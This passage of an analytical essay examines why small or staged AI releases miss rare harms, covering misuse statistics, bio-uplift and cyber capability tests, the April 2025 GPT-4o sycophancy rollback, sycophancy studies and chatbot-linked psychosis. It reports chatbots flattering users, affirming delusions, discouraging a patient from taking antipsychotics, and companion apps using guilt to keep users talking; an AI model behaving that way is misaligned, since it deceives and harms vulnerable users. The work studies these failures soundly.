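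Attackers' technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the other parts of the score. A developer who wanted to include some realistic attackers in an early stage and watch them closely would therefore struggle to identify them by looking for experts.

Suppose the chance of a serious attack is 0.1% in the first month after release and doubles every six months as attack methods spread. After two years, it would be 1.6% a month, so even a perfect measurement of the first month would understate the later risk by a factor of 16. The risk could also fall, because developers ban accounts and improve their filters while defenders repair their systems. Data from the first few weeks can't be used to predict whether attackers or those defending against them will learn faster.

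Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Mythos models during the period covered by its September 2026 account, and cited their safeguards. The safeguards may well have worked, but Mythos Preview had gone only to selected organisations, so Anthropic would probably have found none even without them.

### When one event outweighs the rest

Losses from misuse are also likely to be very unequal. Suppose people use a chatbot to cause 1,000 small harms a year, such as minor frauds, and each does one unit of damage. Suppose also that once every 50 years, on average, someone uses it to cause a catastrophe that does a million units of damage. The small harms total 1,000 units a year. The catastrophe averages 1,000,000 ÷ 50, or 20,000 units a year, which is about 95% of the total expected loss of 21,000.

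Now suppose the developer releases the chatbot to everyone and watches for three months. It will see about 250 small harms. The expected number of catastrophes in that time is 0.25 ÷ 50, or 0.005, so the chance of seeing none is e^(−0.005), or about 99.5%. The developer would almost certainly conclude that misuse causes 1,000 units of harm a year, but the true figure is 21 times as high. By the rule of three, it would need 150 years without a catastrophe to reject a rate of one every 50 years.

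The table repeats the calculation for rarer catastrophes of the same size.

| Average time between catastrophes | Expected loss from them per year | Share of all expected loss | Chance that three months of full release would include none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 20,000 | 95% | 99.5% |
| 500 years | 2,000 | 67% | 99.95% |
| 5,000 years | 200 | 17% | 99.995% |

Three quiet months are almost equally likely in every row, so they give little evidence about which row is right. Someone who initially thought 50 years and 5,000 years were equally plausible would still give the 50-year figure a probability of 49.9% after those three months.

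A developer who relied on its own data would also work on the wrong problem. Halving the number of small harms would prevent 500 units of harm a year, and the improvement would be obvious within weeks. In the 50-year case, cutting the chance of a catastrophe by 2.5% would prevent as much harm, but nobody would ever see the difference.

These figures are invented, and anyone can make a catastrophe dominate the total by imagining a large enough loss, which could justify never releasing anything. Kolt, a legal scholar who writes about "algorithmic black swans", extreme and hard-to-predict harms from AI, argues that regulators should give worst-case outcomes more weight in cost-benefit analysis. The example doesn't need that extra weight, because multiplying probability by loss already assigns 95% of the expected loss to the catastrophe. But a regulator has no good basis for using 50 years in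 the calculation rather than 5,000.

### Testing for ability

Developers can reply that they can test whether a model is able to help an attacker before any attack happens, and hold it back or add safeguards if it is. Many set thresholds in advance, such as OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which Astra reached. If the tests are good, it does not matter that the first users were harmless or that three months is short.

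Mythos is a strong example in favour of this reply. In a few weeks of testing, Anthropic used the model to find thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic reported it to OpenBSD's maintainers, who fixed it. Anthropic learned more about the danger from this testing than it could have from a quiet rollout, without waiting for an attacker to demonstrate it.

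The test was convincing because finding flaws in real software is what an attacker would want the model to do. In biology, a developer cannot test the harmful task itself, so it usually relies on written questions about laboratory work. Leading models outperform experts on these questions, but the developer still has to judge whether someone with the model's answers could do the work by hand.

### A trial with 153 novices

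Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested that judgement directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a study run in the summer of 2025. They gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five tasks that together stood in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 76 people to ordinary internet access and 77 to internet access plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

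The main outcome was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four people with AI did (5.2%), as did five people without it (6.6%). The ratio between the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half, so it doesn't prove that the models were no help.

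The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and roughly 75 people per group would have been enough to detect that difference. But the observed success rate without AI was only 6.6%. At that rate, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate to about 12%. An 80% chance of detecting it would have required about 400 people per group, under the settings used for the rare-harm calculations.

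Other results slightly favoured the AI group. About 69% of its members learned to grow cells, compared with 55% of the others, and the group had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% credible interval, which has a 95% chance of containing the true value under the model, ran from 0.74 to 2.62. An enormous effect looks unlikely, but AI may have had a moderate effect or none.

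Even a moderate effect on a catastrophic harm could matter a great deal. If AI made the once-in-50-years catastrophe 1.42 times as frequent, the expected loss would rise by 8,400 units a year, over eight times the loss from all the small harms. Success at a laboratory task is very different from a successful attack, so the 1.42 is not a direct estimate of how much more frequent catastrophes would become. But a trial of 153 people could not distinguish an increase of that size from no effect.

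The participants also differed from attackers. They were mostly undergraduates who had answered advertisements in the Boston area. The researchers paid them by the hour and did not let them study the tasks at home. An attacker might have a biology degree, several years to spend and a stronger motive. But the trial supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, which a novice attacker would have to obtain. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate, partly because models and people's skill at using them have changed since 2025.

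The trial still exposed a weakness in the written tests. Models that beat experts on those tests often gave novices wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to recognise a bad answer or ask the right follow-up question. A threshold based only on written tests would probably have overstated the danger from novices that summer, though it might have been about right for trained biologists, whom the trial excluded.

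### How often would anyone try?

A model that crosses a threshold in a realistic test has demonstrated a dangerous ability, but a result below the threshold is harder to interpret because the testers may have failed to draw out the model's full ability. Guru and colleagues expect the software that attackers build around a model to matter more over time, and attackers can keep improving that software long after the tests end.

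Even a perfect test of ability would leave the frequency of attacks unknown. The number of successful attacks in a year is the number of serious attempts multiplied by the share that succeed. Suppose a test shows that a model raises that share from 1% to 2%. If there is one serious attempt a year, the model adds an average of one successful attack per century, but if there are 100, it adds an average of one per year.

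The model could also change the number of attempts, for instance by encouraging people who would otherwise have given up. A laboratory test cannot measure this, because the researchers decide who takes part and what they try to do. Professional red-teaming cannot measure it either, because the developer hires red-teamers to attempt attacks.

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, treat inferring real-world harm from test results as an unsolved problem. They note that historical data on improbable, severe events are sparse or absent, so expert estimates may be necessary. However, researchers have hardly explored how well such estimates work for advanced AI. They also warn that putting a number on such a risk can create a false sense of precision.

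If a model could help someone kill a million people, its developer can reasonably add safeguards before knowing how many people would try. But safeguards also block legitimate work, and holding a model back delays its benefits. Deciding how much of either downside to accept, and for how long, requires at least a rough estimate of how often people would try, and neither a threshold nor a rollout without incidents provides one.

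### Time for defenders

Restricted access can be worthwhile even if the developer learns nothing about attackers from it. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic let organisations use Mythos to find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers had an equally capable model. It also offered up to $100 million in free use of the model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) reported that about 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that the company was inviting about 150 more organisations to join.

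Some of the partners quickly used the time to fix flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, according to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*. That was more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

Progress was slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. By May, it had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them, or 14%. Techzine reported that serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average, and that some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

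By November the gap between findings and fixes looked much worse. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by Patrick Garrity, counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger, with 217 marked as fixed. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes in the eight weeks to 2 November.

The ledger probably understates what the project achieved, because it grew out of the open-source scan and leaves out work such as Mozilla's, which produced more fixes than the whole ledger records. Garrity searched public records and found 442 catalogued flaws that he could credit to Anthropic, about twice the number the ledger lists as fixed. But tens of thousands of findings are still unresolved, and a head start helps little when nobody has time to repair the software.

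Garrity, whose company sells information about software flaws, also points out that attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442. He takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. It could equally mean that defenders fixed the flaws in time, or that few attackers yet had a model good enough to find and use them. Seven months with little exploitation would be likely under any of these explanations.

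The head start ends when attackers get a comparable model from Anthropic or anyone else. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, told Wired that people should prepare for such capabilities to be widely available in "6, 12, 24 months", as quoted in The News International's *Project Glasswing explained*. Anthropic cannot extend the head start by restricting its own model for longer if a competitor releases an equivalent one or someone publishes one that anyone can copy. In October 2026, Anthropic loosened its own restrictions and began offering its most capable models, including Claude Mythos 5.1, to any security professional who qualifies for one of three tiers of access.

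A delay also helps more against some attacks than others. A software company can write a patch in days and send it to millions of computers. If a model could help someone make a dangerous virus, six months of restricted access would protect people only if someone used that time to build defences such as vaccines or better disease surveillance, which usually take much longer than a patch.

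## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: how a small test approved a harmful change

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. Researchers call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users at the expense of the truth or the users' own interests. The fault appeared quickly and often in ordinary use. OpenAI had tested the update on a small group of users before release, and they had liked it.

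### A new reward signal

OpenAI first trains a chat model to imitate good example answers. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, OpenAI scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

The April update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They give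 a similar explanation, that the company had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked.

This can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose, as an invented example, that a user asks about a bad business plan. The primary signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.5 and 0.8. If only the primary signal counts, the candid answer scores higher. Once the thumbs signal has more than 40% of the weight, the flattering answer scores higher, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

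### The checks before launch

OpenAI put the update through its usual checks. The offline evaluations, including those of the model's behaviour, generally looked good. The safety evaluations, which included some questions on high-stakes subjects such as suicide, did not block the update.

No test in the launch process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage it. The company had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but had not yet added their work to the process. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

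Staff came to call one version of the update HH. Four employees told the reporters that users in the A/B test preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

The only warning came from expert testers who had talked to the model at length, some of whom said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, the company had a more specific warning than it has described.

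OpenAI then launched the update despite the testers' impressions, because the signals from users were positive. It later called this "the wrong call".

### How the harm improved the results

Every measure in the A/B test, from thumbs clicks to daily use, reflected approval or something close to it. People often like to hear that they are right, so a more sycophantic model can score better on all these measures, and in this test the more flattering version did look better. OpenAI did not record whether users understood their situation better or made wiser decisions after a conversation.

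The test was also a poor check on the training, because both relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-up clicks should do well in a test that counts them, however it earns them.

Adding users to the test would not have helped, because a larger sample reduces random error and OpenAI's problem was that it was measuring the wrong thing. Suppose 55% of 10,000 testers preferred the new version. The margin of error would be about one percentage point. With a million testers, it would shrink to a tenth of a point, and OpenAI would have been even more certain that people liked the update.

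Detecting the harm would have required a different measurement, such as a score for how often the model endorsed a bad plan. A few hundred test questions might have been enough, without involving the public.

### From release to rollback

OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Sam Altman announced that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality.

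Users complained almost at once. One mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) describes a screenshot in which ChatGPT appeared to tell someone it was proud of them for coming off their medication.

By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday 28 April, it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

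OpenAI published two accounts of what had happened. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That might help if people tire of flattery, but a user who depends on a flattering chatbot could stay satisfied for years.

In its second account, published on 2 May, OpenAI made promises that dealt more directly with the failure. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat problems with a model's personality, honesty or reliability as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its A/B tests, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

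### Do people prefer sycophantic answers?

OpenAI inferred from its own data that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested this in two experiments with 1,604 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). The version published in *Science* in 2026 includes a third experiment and has 2,405 participants in total.

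The researchers first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a person had done or planned to do. On general advice questions, human advisers did so 39% of the time. Every model did so more often, by 38 to 55 percentage points, according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask strangers who was in the wrong. Forum users had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models took the posters' side 51% of the time on average.

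In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a conflict of this kind and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with the forum. One also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. In the remaining experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. In half the conversations, the chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do, and in the other half it did not.

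The table gives the estimated effect of a sycophantic answer, compared with a non-sycophantic one, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship | Rating of answer's quality | Willingness to use it again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, tone varied | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined conflict, supposed author varied | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
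| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

Sycophantic answers therefore did well on the kind of outcome an A/B test records, while making people more certain they were right and less willing to make amends. Neither the tone nor the supposed author significantly changed those two effects. In an exploratory analysis of letters that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received a non-sycophantic answer apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of the rest. The other person, who misses out on the apology, has no way to rate the answer.

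Participants reported these intentions after a single exchange, and nobody checked what they later did. All of them lived in the United States. A larger limitation is that the non-sycophantic replies disapproved of what the participant had done. Cheng and colleagues did not test neutral replies or include a group that thought about the conflict without AI. Their results show that validation and disapproval have different effects, but not that an ordinary chatbot leaves people worse off than no chatbot.

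### Evidence that points the other way

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, did include people who had no chatbot. Each of the 1,500 participants made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to share with a stranger, or what a stock market would do. They first said which way they were leaning, then decided with no help, after talking to an ordinary AI model, or after talking to the same model instructed to be more sycophantic.

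The ordinary model was sycophantic too. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's leaning. Yet it moved people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together, and made answers slightly more accurate where there was a correct one. This was probably because the model's advice contained enough useful information to outweigh the flattery. Most of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed expected the model to push people further in the direction they already favoured.

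Making the model more sycophantic weakened this benefit, but people still ended up no further apart than they did without a chatbot. Participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weaker evidence that they were less keen to use it again.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. People dividing money in an experiment have little pride at stake, but someone describing a quarrel with their sister may badly want to hear that she was at fault. Cheng and colleagues also found that sycophantic answers were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, so their participants may have received less of the information that helped people in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment.

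To measure preferences, one study compared validation with disapproval, and the other compared ordinary validation with exaggerated validation. People may like flattery up to a point and dislike it beyond that. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to the level users like best. If so, a company that picks its models by user approval has no reason to make them ever more sycophantic, but also no reason to reduce sycophancy to the level at which people make the best decisions.

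This might also explain why users preferred HH in the A/B test and then complained loudly about it. Praise that is pleasant in one answer may become irritating by the twentieth. Alternatively, most users may have kept liking HH, and the people who complained may not have been typical.

### A success for iterative deployment?

Defenders of iterative deployment can reasonably count this case in their favour. Within three days, ordinary use exposed a fault that OpenAI had failed to act on before launch. The company could restore an older version because the model ran on its own servers, and the episode led it to create tests it should already have had.

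But the fault came to light only after general release. By the second day, the update had gone out across a service with 500 million weekly users. The change was also easy to spot because it was sudden and often absurd. People who had used ChatGPT on Wednesday could tell by the weekend that it was behaving differently.

OpenAI restored a version from late March, called GG internally, while it was publicly apologising for the April update. It described GG as giving "more balanced responses". But Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GG was one of them. The change in GG was less conspicuous, and the version had been in general use for about a month without prompting a rollback. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have meant losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

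Suppose users notice a ten-point jump on some scale of sycophancy but not a two-point jump. A company that released five updates, each two points more sycophantic than the last, would end up in the same place as one that made the whole change at once. Each A/B test would compare the new version only with the one before it, and users would, if anything, slightly prefer the new one. Nobody would see the ten-point difference unless they had kept the first version to compare with.

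### Sycophancy after the rollback

GPT-4o remained fairly sycophantic until OpenAI replaced it as the default. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that August, reports a sycophancy score of 0.145 for the most recent GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users of GPT-5 and 75% less common among paying users. An A/B test could now detect sycophancy because OpenAI had started scoring answers for it. The company had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so part of the improvement may be limited to what that score measures.

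Outside researchers found a smaller improvement. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested the chat product itself and found that GPT-5 pushed back more than GPT-4o but still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn. The paper also tested GPT-5 through the API, which software developers use, and found the opposite balance of good and bad behaviour from the one another team had found with the same prompts less than two months earlier. A single measurement of a model's sycophancy may therefore go out of date quickly.

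Some users complained that GPT-5 was colder. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, according to four employees cited by Hill and Valentino-DeVries. He linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. That month OpenAI also updated the model to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes new tests added with the update, including one for emotional reliance. OpenAI was now measuring some of the harms it had missed, but it still had a commercial reason to make ChatGPT more agreeable.

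Thumbs-up clicks are probably not the only cause of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tracked three families of openly available models through their training. All three validated users much more once they were trained on example answers, a stage that in OpenAI's process comes before any reward for pleasing people. If commercial models develop the same way, removing the new reward signal would have reduced GPT-4o's sycophancy but not eliminated it.

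Later models from other companies show no steady trend. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports average sycophancy scores of 1.43 for Google's Gemini 2.0 models, 1.83 for Gemini 2.5 and 1.48 for Gemini 3.0. Anthropic's own audit gave Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 1.60 on a scale from 1 to 10, slightly better than Opus 5's 1.77, according to *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026). These scores come from different tests, so we cannot use them to compare the two companies' models. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 models from eight companies and also found no clear trend over time.

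Even a good score may not apply to the product people use. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) tested four models, including ChatGPT-5.3, with the same 1,000 prompts through both the consumer interface and the API. As the title indicates, sycophancy differed between the two. An outside tester who uses only the API could therefore misjudge how sycophantic the public version is.

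Many tests also look at only one answer, although people often repeat themselves and push back. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, had a simulated user put pressure on eight widely used models over five exchanges, in 500 scenarios. The models tended to agree more as the conversation went on. When the researchers told them to put accuracy first, the models often became cold and dismissive instead. The team deliberately favoured scenarios that another model had already failed, so its failure rates would overstate how often this happens in ordinary use. Five exchanges are also far fewer than a regular user has in a month.

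## Chatbots and mental illness: evidence that came after mass use

A few of the people who talk to a chatbot for hours a day over several weeks have lost touch with reality during that time. This is popularly called AI psychosis, an informal label, not a diagnosis, for psychotic symptoms that begin or get worse alongside heavy chatbot use. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) lists three themes that recur in reported cases: a spiritual awakening or mission, a belief that the chatbot is conscious or even a god, and a romance that the user thinks is mutual. Most of these people have delusions, which are false beliefs that evidence does not shift, but few have the hallucinations or disordered thinking common in schizophrenia.

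ChatGPT already had hundreds of millions of weekly users by the time researchers first counted cases in a hospital's records. The evidence still doesn't establish whether chatbots cause psychosis or, if they do, how often.

### A warning before any cases

Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University in Denmark, suggested in a 2023 editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* that chatbots might worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis. A chatbot seems alive, but the user knows it is a machine. He thought this contradiction could feed delusions, especially if the chatbot confirmed strange ideas. According to PsyPost, there were no verified cases at the time, so he wrote hypothetical examples. In these, one person believes a foreign intelligence agency is spying on them through the chatbot, and another thinks they have used ChatGPT to devise a plan to save the planet.

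Chatbot users and especially their relatives then began sending him real examples, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*. In August 2025 he published a second editorial on the subject. He asked clinicians to start by writing up their own cases, with their patients' consent.

### Newspapers, courts and clinics

Journalists supplied most of the early evidence. Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026), in *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, searched for news articles about specific people whose mental health deteriorated around the time they used a chatbot. They found 71 articles, published between September 2025 and January 2026, about 36 cases. Of the 61 articles with enough detail to classify, 35 reported a death by suicide. Chat logs or screenshots were the main evidence in 34, and only one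 cited police or medical documents.

These percentages are shares of news reports, so a death that ten newspapers covered counts ten times, and someone who recovered without press coverage isn't counted. Chung and colleagues also had no figure for how many people used chatbots in the same way without coming to harm.

Some families and users sued chatbot companies. The family of a teenager who died by suicide sued Google and Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, alleging that a Character.AI chatbot had drawn him into an emotional relationship and contributed to his death. The two companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbot was to blame. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicide. In a court filing that November, OpenAI denied causing his death and argued that he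 had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

Other suits concern delusions. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) describes a Canadian man with no psychiatric diagnosis who began by using ChatGPT for his son's school assignment. Over three weeks he became convinced that he had invented a groundbreaking mathematical formula, and he stopped sleeping and eating properly. He later sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had caused his delusions.

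Doctors' case reports have better medical detail, but they are few, and they show how hard it is to separate the chatbot's effect from other causes. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who arrived at a London emergency department after a week of strange behaviour. He had slept about five hours over six nights. He thought his brain had been "rewired and perfected", in the report's words, and that scientists should study its connection to AI.

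The man gave his doctors a transcript of his conversation with ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-4o. The chatbot had given him some sensible advice, such as to get enough sleep and not to quit his job without a plan. But it also affirmed his spiritual awakening, played down the possibility that he was manic, and suggested ways to promote his revelations. After a hospital doctor prescribed him an antipsychotic, ChatGPT discouraged him from taking it, and he refused the drug.

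Just before this, however, he had taken a large dose of psilocybin mushrooms along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative. His recovery doesn't show whether the chatbot contributed, because the hospital not only stopped him using ChatGPT but also kept him away from drugs and gave him medication, sleep and therapy.

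In an earlier American case, a 26-year-old woman came to believe that she could talk to her dead brother through a chatbot, which told her she was not crazy. She had also been short of sleep and taking prescription stimulants, which complicates this case too.

### How a conversation might feed a delusion

Olisaeloka and colleagues propose a cycle that often begins with a mundane task, such as help with work. The chatbot is useful, so the person comes to trust it and moves on to personal or philosophical subjects. Someone who is lonely or under stress may keep going for hours, because the chatbot is always available. They don't fear its judgement, so they mention odd ideas they might have kept from a friend. The chatbot agrees, and sometimes makes up facts in support. The person becomes more convinced and expresses the idea more forcefully, which prompts an even more enthusiastic reply. Meanwhile,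 they withdraw from the people who might have told them they were wrong.

Longer conversations also change the model's behaviour. A chatbot bases each reply on the text in its context window, the amount it can take in at once. The original ChatGPT's window held about 3,000 words, so the start of a conversation soon dropped out of it. Some current models can take in more than a million tokens, the length of several novels, and some products also remember details from one conversation to the next. Models imitate patterns in the text they are given, so a long conversation full of delusional ideas makes further delusional replies more likely. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) argue in *"AI Psychosis" in Context* that these delusions could not have taken their present form without long, continuous conversations.

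If that is right, even a very careful trial of ChatGPT in 2022 would have missed this harm, because the product could not yet sustain the conversations that lead to it. Developers later added longer context windows and memory to improve the product, and in a short test both would have looked like improvements, since most people are glad when a chatbot remembers what they told it yesterday.

Some companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or partners, also discourage people from leaving. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises an audit of six leading apps. When users said goodbye, five used tactics such as guilt or hints that the user would miss something, and these tactics made people stay longer.

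The cycle is a hypothesis based largely on news stories and case reports. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven articles on AI psychosis, of which six were conceptual and one tested chatbots on simulated users. Olisaeloka and colleagues acknowledge that the cycle could start with the illness, which might lead someone to use a chatbot heavily and then worsen because of that use.

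### OpenAI's estimates

OpenAI could look for warning signs in its own traffic. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), it estimated that among people who use ChatGPT in a given week, 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations that include explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap. With 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million.

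These figures count people whose messages contained certain signs, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them. Someone who had schizophrenia for years before opening an account would be in the 0.07%, and so would someone whom ChatGPT persuaded to call a doctor. The World Health Organization estimates that about 1 person in 300 has schizophrenia, which is more than four times OpenAI's figure. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because many people with schizophrenia have no obvious symptoms in a given week or would not reveal them to a chatbot. But 0.07% is low enough that chatbots need not have caused any of the cases.

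The estimates also depend heavily on the detector's accuracy. Suppose that 0.05% of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, and that the detector finds 80% of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.03% of other users, it will flag 0.07% of users in total, and more than 40% of those will be false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives to find enough real cases, and that small changes in method can alter the results substantially.

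OpenAI published the figures together with results from its October update to GPT-5. It estimated that the update reduced replies that broke its guidelines by 65% both in conversations about severe mental health symptoms and in those about suicide and self-harm, and by about 80% in those showing emotional reliance. It also asked psychiatrists and psychologists to compare the updated model with GPT-4o on difficult conversations. They found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers from the updated model, depending on the subject, but pairs of experts agreed on whether an answer was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time.

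An automated grader judged that the updated model followed the guidelines in 92% of more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, compared with 27% for the previous version of GPT-5. OpenAI had picked conversations that were likely to go wrong, so the older model's 73% failure rate on this test overstates how often it failed people in distress. Still, that version had been the default for the public, and it had come out months after the sycophancy scandal of April 2025. OpenAI did not add emergencies such as psychosis to the standard safety tests for future models until the October update.

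All these results concern the quality of ChatGPT's replies, not whether fewer users became ill after the update.

### Hospital records

Hospital records contain the diagnoses that OpenAI lacks, but they rarely mention chatbots. In Denmark, Østergaard and two colleagues searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty common misspellings. According to PsyPost, the search found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two of the researchers read the notes and judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of these patients, mostly by worsening delusions, but sometimes suicidal thoughts or an eating disorder.

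Such notes became more common over time. Aarhus University's *New research* quotes Østergaard as saying that staff awareness probably explains part of the increase, and that there are many more cases than the 38 found, because a case appears in the records only if someone wrote it down. He and his colleagues do not claim to have proved that chatbots caused the harm. They also found patients who used chatbots in ways that may have helped, for example to understand their symptoms or to feel less lonely.

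A larger American study, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026), followed in October 2026. The researchers searched notes from December 2022 to April 2026 at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care, 73 had a psychotic disorder and a relevant mention of AI in their notes. The researchers classified 28 of these 73 as having AI psychosis, meaning that chatbot use had made their psychosis worse. Another 17 had used AI in unremarkable ways, such as looking up recipes. The remaining 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use.

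Of the 28 patients with AI psychosis, 17 (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 18% of those with unremarkable use and 29% of those who only had delusions about AI. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable early in a psychotic illness. Alternatively, doctors may ask more about a patient's recent life when the symptoms are new, and so learn about chatbot use that they would miss in someone they have treated for years.

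A person may already have been mentally ill before a first psychotic episode. Of the same 28 patients, 25 had already taken psychiatric medication and 16 had been in a psychiatric hospital. The researchers judged that the chatbot had set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three cases and had amplified existing symptoms in 18.

Doctors documented 24 of the 28 cases after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, or about one a month, compared with one every four months before. Bergson and colleagues say GPT-4o's flattery may be part of the reason, but note that their design cannot establish cause. The 24 cases are weak evidence about GPT-4o in particular, because ChatGPT's audience grew several times over in the same period and doctors heard much more about AI psychosis. Doctors also named ChatGPT in only 15 of the 28 cases, and the period after May 2024 includes many later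 models.

### Three percentages that measure different things

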